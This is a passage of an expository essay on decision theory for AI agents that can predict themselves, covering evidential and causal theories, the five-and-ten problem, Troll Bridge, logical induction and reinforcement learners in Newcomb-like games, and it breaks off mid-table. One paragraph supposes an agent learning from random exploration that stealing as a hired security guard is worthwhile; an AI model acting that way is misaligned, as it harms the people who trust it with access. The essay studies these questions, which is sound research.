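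Evidence about past behaviour quickly reduces this uncertainty. After the agent has seen N earlier choices drawn at the shared rate, the gap is 1 / (2a + N + 1). With N = 1 this is below 0.5 for every positive a, so with these payoffs an evidential agent defects after remembering a single choice, whether that choice was to cooperate or defect. Suppose a is 0.01 and the agent remembers cooperating. If it cooperates again, the copy very probably cooperates too, and the value of cooperating, V, is about 0.99. If it defects, its record contains one choice of each kind, so the copy has an even chance of cooperating, and defecting is worth 1. A larger reward for mutual cooperation would lower the required gap, so the agent could see more of its record before it switched to defecting.

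These figures treat the agent's act as one more draw at the shared rate, as the agent would if it weren't sure that its reasoning controlled the draw. An agent that was certain it would follow EDT, and certain of the answer, would already know its rate. The independence of the draws matters too. If an operator runs both copies with the same random seed, so that identical inputs always produce identical outputs, then c is 1 and d is 0. EDT recommends cooperating however well the agent knows its rate. An evidential agent of this kind therefore needs to know some engineering details about how its operator runs it, as well as facts about its own character. (Whether training would make two copies cooperate is a separate matter.)

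### Does EDT lead agents to avoid evidence?

In these examples, EDT agents can do better when they know less about themselves. Two evidential copies that don't know their rate may cooperate and get 1 each, while two that know it defect and get 0. If someone offered to show both copies their records, and each was sure the other would make the same decision, each would give up some of its payoff to avoid seeing them.

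Lewis complained in 1981, with Newcomb's problem in mind, that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it has agents manage the news about the world when they should be improving the world. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is the wrong example. They argue that one-boxing can't be ostrich-like in itself, since FDT also recommends it, and for reasons other than its being good news. They offer a case in which EDT's recommendation differs from those of both CDT and FDT.

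Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes either red or green, and the probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it flashes red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light. Should he pay?

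Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is someone who pays, his earlier payment may have caused the red light he sees, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. To calculate how much weaker, Isaacs and Levinstein make one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light, which is equally likely to belong to either round.

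If John doesn't pay, the chance of a dim red light is 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so his probability of torture is 0.9.

If he pays, the first-round chances are the same. In the second round, the light is red either because he rigged it or because it came up red anyway. After tails the chance of this is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and after heads it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Averaged over the two rounds, the chance of a dim red light is 0.945 after tails and 0.145 after heads:

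P(torture | red, pays) = 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867

As EDT measures it, paying therefore lowers the probability of torture by about 3.3 percentage points. EDT recommends paying as long as torture is worse for him than losing about $60, even if he ends up paying in both rounds. Yet the kidnappers torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't. Payers see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar. The familiar question about why two-boxers aren't rich counts against EDT here, since its followers are tortured just as often and have less money.

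The distinction between bright and dim lights avoids a dispute about memory loss. Some philosophers hold that when John sees a red light, he should learn only that he sees red at least once. On this view, if the red lights were identical, his probability of torture would be 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whether or not he paid, and EDT wouldn't recommend paying. When the two lights always differ, this view gives the same figures as its rivals.

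Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that the tickle defence can't help here, because John's actual choice in the other round matters, not any motive he might notice. They are right about motives, but if John already knew his policy, and his choices in the two rounds were independent draws from it, he would learn nothing about the other round by choosing, so he would keep his dollar. For EDT to recommend that John pay even when he knows his policy, any departure from the policy in one round would have to come with a matching departure in the other. Isaacs and Levinstein concede in a footnote that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they are sceptical of such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option, as in Egan's cases.

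The light is evidence about a coin, so the case doesn't directly concern evidence about oneself. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem that is closer to the case of the copies and their records. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent that knows the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent pays not to know. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's payment, because the agent is stopping its later self from making a choice that it now considers bad. The copies who leave their records closed can give the same reason, but John can't, because he has no later decision to make.

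Ahmed defends EDT by applying the word "ostrich" only to a theory that would tell people to tamper with their own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that convinces them all is well. EDT doesn't recommend such a pill, since taking it is no evidence that all is well. By the same reasoning, an evidential agent has no reason to refuse a test of its own character just because the result might be bad. It has a reason to refuse only if accepting the test would itself be evidence of something bad, or if knowing the result would lead it to make a worse choice later.

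A small extension of Demski's case shows how easily accepting a test can become bad news. Suppose that before deciding whether to smoke, the robots can take a test that reveals their type, at a tiny loss of utility. A smoke-lover calculates that the result would free it to smoke whichever type it turned out to be, which is worth 10. A robot that dislikes smoking would abstain anyway, so it declines the test. Taking the test is therefore evidence of being a smoke-lover, just as smoking was. The same equation applies, and evidential smoke-lovers take the test at only about 1.5 times the exploration rate. If the designers tested every robot without asking, the result would be just as informative, but a robot's being tested would not be evidence of its type, so the smoke-lovers would learn their type and smoke.

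Causal smoke-lovers have no such reason to refuse the test. In Demski's original case, it is useless to them, since they smoke anyway. In Treutlein's reversed case, where they lose 10 units through ignorance, a causal smoke-lover would give up as much as 5 units for the test, because it expects an even chance of learning that it can safely smoke and would otherwise abstain.

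## Agents that cannot compute their own choice in advance

Demski's robots lack a fact about themselves that somebody could tell them. An agent can also have every such fact and still not know what it will do, because it hasn't had time to work out what the facts imply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know. If its input came from a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin to find out the output. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, we are unsure of the output only because we haven't done the calculation, and looking at the world won't help.

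An agent that can read its own source code may still be unable to compute its choice in advance. Its choice is a logical fact, because it is the output of a known program on a known input. The obvious way to find that output is to run the program, but the agent will have already chosen by the time the program finishes.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about a choice that follows logically from what it knows. A coherent agent that knew its own program and inputs would be as sure of its choice as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

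An agent that is certain of its act can't use EDT to evaluate its other options, even though such certainty might seem ideal for the tickle defence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that conditioning on those options means dividing zero by zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can avoid the division by using proofs instead of probabilities. It looks for proofs about what follows from each act and takes the act with the best proven result. This can fail, as in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that wants only money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the bad reasoning: I care about money, so if I choose the $5, it must be worth more than the $10, and therefore I should choose the $5.

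Demski and Garrabrant give a formal version. The agent's program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes, so we would expect no such proof to exist. But if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of this statement:

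P: If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0.

In formal logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. "If I take the $10 I get $0" is therefore true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds it, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
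4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much from its own code and the world's.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the long search allows the agent to find the proof. Searching for the shortest proofs first helps in this simple world, where an ordinary proof that $10 is more than $5 is very short. But if someone replaces the world's program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the spurious proof can become shorter than the ordinary one.

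A little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Another agent might be nearly certain that it will take the left-hand path, and think it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then has a defined value, but a terrible one, because an agent with damaged circuits would make many other mistakes. If that is the agent's only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the paths. The prisoners who feared correlated slips had a similar problem, since they too could imagine the other act only as a malfunction.

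One reader, commenting on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, argued that the problem arises only because theorists use the "if" of logic to express counterfactuals. This diagnosis seems right, but a replacement is harder to find because it has to specify what would happen if a program returned something that it provably doesn't return. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles. One of their attempts uses graphical models and the other proof search.

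### The chicken rule, and an agent that pays

A simpler repair is the chicken rule, under which an agent that can prove it will do an act does something else. If an agent with this rule could prove that it would take the $5, it would take the $10, and its logic would have proved something false. So if its logic is sound, no such proof exists. The spurious argument fails at its second step, because an agent that found a proof of P could then prove that it would take the $5, and the rule would make it take the $10. The rule also keeps the probability of every act above zero, so EDT can evaluate them all.

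The rule achieves this by keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice, which can be expensive. Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, describes an evidential agent that trades stocks. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and reads the agent's code to predict whether it would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher emails the agent to ask for the money in only two cases:

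(a) There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.

(b) There is a scandal, and the agent won't pay.

The email explains all of this but doesn't say which case holds. If the agent pays, it must be in case (a), so it loses $100 million. If it refuses, it must be in case (b), so it loses $150 million. EDT recommends paying. Yet paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and agents that pay do much worse overall:

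| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the email and pays $100 million | No email, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | No email, loses nothing | Gets the email and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

This case has the same structure as the blackmail letter about termites, but here the researcher's forecast comes from the agent's code, so the tickle defence can apply. An agent that knew what its code would return would also know the forecast, and could work out from the forecast and the email whether there is a scandal. Refusing is better in both cases. If the forecast is that the agent will pay, there is no scandal, and refusing saves $100 million. If the forecast is that it will refuse, the scandal is real, and paying would only add to the loss.

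In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Demski pointed out that the chicken rule blocks this defence. The agent can't prove what it will do, because it can't rule out that the chicken rule will take over. It still knows that the researcher predicts correctly, so paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and it pays. The chicken rule takes over only if the agent's logic is inconsistent, but a consistent agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't use this fact to work out its choice.

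Demski added that an agent that knew about the scheme in advance would send the researcher's emails straight to spam. Fallenstein took this as a sign that EDT is unstable, because its agents want to restrict their own future choices. CDT has a similar weakness. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to make itself unable to take both boxes if it could do so before the predictor makes its forecast.

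### Exploration

Giving the agent an exploration rate is another way to keep every act possible. If an agent in the five-and-ten problem acts at random in one game out of a hundred, it will sometimes take the $10 and find that it gets $10. Exploration thus gives the agent evidence about taking the $10, as well as a non-zero probability of doing so. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

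They also describe a case where an agent learns the wrong lesson from exploration. The agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft wouldn't show up as a plan to steal, and the interviewer might not think it was worth punishing. The agent could therefore learn from exploration that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole as a matter of course, the interviewer would see this in its code and wouldn't hire it. Exploration shows the results of an act that nobody could predict, and the same act can have different results when others can predict it.

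### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a more troubling counterexample, which Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version without the troll, in which one act is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other is worth 5.

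Suppose first that the agent relies on proofs, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, and that the troll blows up the bridge if those axioms are inconsistent. Let B be the statement "if I cross, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove B, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I can prove that crossing has a better result than B describes.
3. I have then proved that crossing leads to two incompatible results, so I have proved that I don't cross. But I do cross, and my logic can prove that too by tracing my code. My logic is therefore inconsistent.
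4. The troll blows up the bridge, so B is true.
5. I have now shown that if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent wades through the stream. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge would have been perfectly safe.

Refusing to cross is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent. Demski objects that the agent ends up certain that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. His version with probabilities turns this into a harmful mistake. The agent now follows EDT and gives probability zero to anything it can refute. It also follows a form of the chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

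Suppose this agent can prove B. Then it values crossing at −10, which is worse than the stream. If it crosses anyway, it can only be because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. So once again B is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem makes it provable. An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. This agent values it at −10, no matter how unlikely it thinks it is that its logic is faulty. It would stay off the bridge even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 to it instead of −10.

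Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also treats crossing at random as a dumb reason to cross and punishes it, because the proof then works much as before. Demski says that an agent using logical induction (a method of assigning probabilities to logical statements) could cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop, but he doesn't give the derivation. An ordinary reinforcement learner that starts with a high estimate of the value of crossing keeps crossing, because it doesn't use proofs.

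Demski calls the puzzle "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion because it would make the agent cross and the bridge blow up. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

One reader thought this reasoning was sane because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski answered that an agent should work out the consequences of an act before deciding that the act would be insane. Otherwise a chess player could reject a good move by reasoning that only a madman would make it and that a madman would play the rest of the game badly. The reader has a good case for the agent that acts only on proofs, but the defence doesn't apply to the second version, where the agent weighs probabilities and doesn't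 need to prove its own consistency before crossing.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says an agent can easily pass the test by following CDT. He uses the name broadly, for any theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent did them, whether the links are physical or logical. Such a theory can treat the consistency of arithmetic as unaffected by the agent's crossing. But it needs a way to evaluate counterpossibles, so it runs into the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. Dropping the chicken rule instead would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

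### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues approach self-prediction differently, by letting the agent be unsure of logical facts and improve its estimates over time. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. Each logical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 70%, traders can buy or sell that statement's share for 70 cents. Roughly, the agent is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

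The traders needn't wait for proofs of everything they bet on. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying out only on proofs would give the probability that a statement is provable, not the probability that it is true. Logical induction instead checks that traders stay within their budgets in every world consistent with the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". A statement and its negation can then have probabilities that sum to 1 even if neither has a proof.

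Suppose the agent faces a similar choice every day and always takes the $10, but its price for "I will take the $10 today" stays at 70 cents. A trader can buy one share a day and make 30 cents on each, without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way indefinitely, so the price has to rise towards $1. The agent can learn this pattern without computing its choice in advance. In the same way, a logical inductor that can't calculate distant digits of π learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular digit is a 7.

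The method also works for an agent that tries to defy its own predictions. Suppose the agent takes the $5 whenever its price for "I will take the $5" is below 50 cents, and takes the $10 otherwise. If the price stayed at 60 cents, the agent would keep taking the $10, and a trader could profit by selling. If it stayed at 40 cents, the agent would keep taking the $5, and a trader could profit by buying. The price therefore settles near 50 cents, where neither trade offers an easy profit.

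These results are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical, uses resources inefficiently, and doesn't make decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't give effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. A logical inductor may therefore predict its own choices badly for a very long time.

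Using the probabilities to choose also creates a problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that takes whichever bill has the higher expected value conditional on taking it. This agent may take the $5 forever. If it never takes the $10, bets about what the $10 would bring are called off, so no trader can make money by correcting a bad price. The probability of taking the $10 and the probability of taking it and getting nothing both shrink towards zero, so the formula again approaches zero divided by zero, and the market doesn't determine the ratio.

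A reader of Garrabrant's post replied that the chicken rule isn't needed in some idealised settings, such as one with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. On this view, the difficulty comes from approximating the ideal. That may be true, but an agent with limited computation has to approximate, so it would still face the difficulty.

### Agents that test promises

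Logical induction evaluates beliefs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, evaluate choices directly, in a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

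1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward from the decision, so hypotheses that overestimate their rewards go broke. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis that has gone broke can eventually bid again.

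This solves the repeated five-and-ten problem. Let $10 count as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. An agent that always takes the $5 can't keep estimating its reward at more than 0.5 without breaking the first condition. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" then predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test it. The prediction is correct every time, so the agent can no longer justify rejecting the hypothesis. Unlike a logical inductor, this agent can't keep a false belief about the $10 by never taking it.

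The same reasoning leads the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is always right, and divide the prizes by $1,001,000 so that the largest is 1. Taking one box then always yields about 0.999, and taking both yields about 0.001. The hypothesis "take one box and get 0.999" is always accurate, so the agent must average at least 0.999 in the long run, which requires taking one box nearly every time. The two conditions depend only on rewards the agent actually receives, so they don't account for a causal decision theorist's objection that the agent could have had another $1,000 in each round.

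Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately left those rewards out because they can lead to contradictions. In their Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain option, and 0 if it doesn't. No deterministic agent can know all logical facts and always choose the better option here, because it would know its own choice and then want the other option. An agent that tests promises learns to take the certain 0.5, since the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

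Such agents generally choose as EDT recommends in simple Newcomb-like problems, and they seem to share its weaknesses. Suppose Fallenstein's researcher repeats the scheme many times, and each email counts as one decision. Paying always costs $100 million and refusing always costs $150 million, so the agent learns to pay. It doesn't learn that it would get far fewer emails if it refused, because the conditions concern only the reward in the current round.

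In a prisoner's dilemma between two agents of this kind, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that almost any pattern of play can be stable as long as each player does better than it could guarantee itself. With the payoffs used earlier for the sampled agent and its copy, each can guarantee itself 0 by defecting. Steady cooperation gives each player 1, so it can be stable. But so can a pattern in which both defect 99% of the time and both cooperate the other 1%, which gives each player 0.01, so the theory doesn't predict that such agents will steadily cooperate.

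### Evidence about logical facts

"Logical EDT" is EDT for an agent that treats its act as evidence about logical facts as well as physical ones. An agent that follows "logical CDT" holds fixed any logical facts it regards as causes of its decision, and treats its act as affecting only what depends on that act. There is an argument that learned agents will follow logical EDT unless their designers take steps to prevent it. Suppose a developer trains a predictor on records of past situations, acts and outcomes. The records don't distinguish logical unknowns from physical ones. If an act was correlated with a fact in the past, the predictor will use the act to predict the fact, whether the fact is logical or physical.

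Suppose the records cover 1,000 games between two programs that share some code. Both cooperated in 450 games, both defected in 450, and they differed in 100, split evenly. The predictor learns that when one program cooperates, the other cooperates 90% of the time, and when one defects, the other cooperates 10% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. These estimates are the same whether the programs matched because of a shared random seed or because the same calculation gave both the same answer. A designer who wanted to keep the predictor from using such correlations would have to represent logical facts separately and stop the predictor from learning about them, which would also make its predictions worse.

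One reply is that the tickle defence removes most of these correlations. For example, a law of physics might affect both the number of planets and how much people like chewing gum. If the law affects gum-chewing only through people's tastes, someone who knows his tastes learns nothing about planets by chewing gum. Logical EDT and logical CDT would then agree, and cases where they don't are surprisingly hard to construct. But correlated slips are still a problem, as when an agent sometimes ignores its own conclusion and acts on impulse. A defender of EDT can say that the agent should regard itself as choosing its conclusion, not its final act. This is sensible, but the predictor won't reflect this change automatically, because the records contain only acts.

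Another reply is that learning about logical facts from one's act doesn't solve every problem in which others predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, so EDT recommends showing it. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so when she hides a card he knows it is high, and she loses $1. On average she loses 50 cents a game. If she always hid her card, Bob would say 50% and she would lose only 25 cents. EDT still recommends showing the low card because, once she has seen it, EDT gives no weight to the games in which she would have drawn a high one.

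Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, put the idea of a learned self-predictor into exact form. Their agent considers many possible "universes", each of which specifies how the agent itself behaves as well as everything around it. When the agent acts, it gives more weight to the universes that made the act likely:

new weight = old weight × (probability of the act in that universe) / (average probability of the act)

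Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, the agent and its copy each cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other they each cooperate 10% of the time. If the agent cooperates, its probability for the first universe rises to 0.9, and the chance that the copy cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it defects, the chance is 18%. A causal version of the agent would update its probabilities for the universes only after observing something outside itself, so it would put the copy's chance of cooperating at 50% for either act. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also think it fits current machine-learning models better, since those models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

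To avoid dividing by zero, they require the agent to give every possible history some probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Including one completely random universe is enough. Every conditional probability is then defined, though not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem considers only two universes, one in which it always takes the $5 and gets $5, and a random one with a weight of 0.001. Taking the $10 would convince it that it lived in the random universe. If that universe paid $0, $1, $5 and $10 equally often, the agent would expect to get only $4 from taking the $10.

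It would therefore take the $5, get $5 as expected, and become even more confident in its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into behaviour that is nearly optimal according to the agents' own beliefs, and this agent already meets that standard. It would need a reason to try the $10, such as the tests that Oesterheld and colleagues require.

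## What reinforcement learning settles on when others predict the learner

Many trained systems never calculate an expected utility or search for a proof. Reinforcement learning makes an act more likely when it has earned more reward, and the resulting behaviour may match CDT or EDT even if the system represents neither theory. To predict what such a system will do, we need to know which behaviour its training favours.

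In most reinforcement learning theory, rewards depend on the situation and on what the learner does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting where rewards also depend directly on the learner's policy. In its example, a self-driving car compares careful and aggressive driving by picking one at random each day. Other motorists don't know which it has picked, so they treat it the same way every day, and the experiment will probably favour careful driving. But if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, motorists will learn that they can bully these cars. Journeys will take much longer, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. The experiment measured the value of a careful day for a car with a mixed policy, which differs from the value of always driving carefully.

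Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly like this. For example, most of what happens to a car depends on how it drives, regardless of its reputation.

### Newcomb's problem as a training environment

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee the random draws from it. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is always worth 5.

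one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

average for the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| How often the learner takes one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box. Yet whatever the learner's current policy is, taking both boxes earns 5 more.

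Bell and colleagues analyse value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each act. After each trial, the learner moves its estimate for the act it took a little closer to the reward it received:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The learner usually takes the act with the higher estimate and sometimes explores. Suppose it starts by taking one box half the time. Its estimates approach 5 for one box and 10 for both, so it takes both more often. When it takes one box only 10% of the time, the rewards have fallen to 1 and 6, and taking both still looks better by 5. If this continues, it ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

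Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind converges to a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is among the best given that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner almost always chooses the act with the highest estimate in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Suppose the learner had converged to a policy under which some other act earned more. Once its estimates became accurate, that act would have a higher estimate, and the learner would change its policy, so it couldn't have converged. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

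CDT gives the same answer, for a similar reason. The learner compares the two acts under a single policy, so the chance that the opaque box is full is the same for both. An evidential agent that knew its exact policy would also take both boxes, like the sampled agents discussed earlier. We therefore can't tell from the learner's behaviour which theory describes it better.

The result would be different if the predictor could foresee individual acts. With the original 90% predictor, one-boxing earns far more on average than two-boxing, whatever the learner's policy, so an ordinary learner would learn to take one box. This may explain why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the "maximum expected utility solution", which in Newcomb's problem usually means one-boxing.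 Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for artificial agents, because someone with an agent's source code can work out its probabilities but may not be able to foresee a pseudo-random draw.

If the learner stops exploring, it can converge to any policy that always takes the same act, including one-boxing, because it no longer learns what the other act would earn. In the repeated five-and-ten problem, an agent that never tried the $10 lost money, but here the learner earns 10 instead of 5 because it never discovers that two-boxing earns more for any given prediction.

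The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will converge. Suppose a learner takes whichever act has the higher estimate, except that it explores 1% of the time, and each estimate is the average of all past rewards for that act. It starts by taking one box, so its estimate for that act stays near 10. When it explores by taking both boxes, it usually gets 15, so its estimate for taking both eventually rises above its estimate for taking one, and it switches. The predictor responds to the new policy, so taking both now usually earns 5. The estimate for taking both soon falls below the estimate for taking one, which has hardly changed, and the learner switches back. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the learner taking one box about 98% of the time and earning nearly 10 per round.

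Bell and colleagues derive conditions on long-run frequencies that allow this behaviour. As exploration fades out, an action's frequency can fall towards zero even though it gives a high reward when the learner tries it, provided that it gives a low reward once it becomes the policy. But if the same learner starts by taking both boxes, it has no reason to stop, since taking one box then yields almost nothing. Two otherwise identical learners can therefore end up with very different rewards if their initial estimates differ.

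### Learners that settle badly or never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the environment change continuously with the policy, but it may not be a good one. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game against an opponent that follows the learner's own policy. Matching on act *a* earns 2, matching on act *b* earns 1, and failing to match earns nothing. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because switching to *a* while the opponent still chose *b* would earn nothing. A learner can therefore settle on *b* and earn 1, even though always choosing *a* would earn 2.

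In Death in Damascus, the best policy is ratifiable, but some learners can't follow it. Suppose the learner gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the learner's current policy assigns to that city. Choosing each city half the time earns 5 per round on average. A learner that takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from rare exploration, never has a policy close to half and half. With a 1% exploration rate, it earns about 0.2 per round. It may divide its time equally between the cities in the long run, but this doesn't help because Death responds to its current policy.

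Softmax learners choose each act with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated reward. A temperature setting controls how random their choices are, and the designer lowers it during learning. Bell and colleagues tested these learners on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 on average. In at least 20,000 simulations at each of many cooling speeds, the learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

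Slow cooling doesn't always lead to convergence. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem as a counterexample. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose among three acts with equal probability, and when a softmax learner nears that policy, its estimates tend to push it away again. They prove that, under a condition that slowly cooling softmax learners satisfy, the learner almost surely never converges.

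They also suspect that learners fail to converge in a simpler game, though they couldn't prove it. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations, the learners kept switching favourite acts and stayed with each one for longer and longer.

The learners do better in this game because they don't converge. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three acts equally often, which wins a third of the games, loses a third, and averages −3, the lowest average of any policy. Always playing rock averages 0, because the opponent always plays rock too. A learner with a 1% exploration rate that keeps changing its favourite act still plays its current favourite 99% of the time, so nearly all its games are draws and it averages about −0.09.

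### Copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used earlier (1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for a lone defector against −1 for the cooperator). If the learner cooperates with probability x and its copy with probability y, then

expected payoff = xy − x(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y = 2y − x

Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises its copy's by 2. Since the two are copies, they cooperate with the same probability p, and each has an expected payoff of 2p − p = p. This is highest when p = 1, so the best shared policy is always to cooperate.

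Training can still lead to defection. Developers often train language models with group-relative updates, in which they sample several responses to one prompt, grade each response, and make the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Suppose 8 of the 16 responses in a group cooperate, and each response's grade is its average payoff against the other 15.

cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

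defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The average grade is 0.5, so the update makes defection more likely. The same happens with any mixture of cooperators and defectors:

| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
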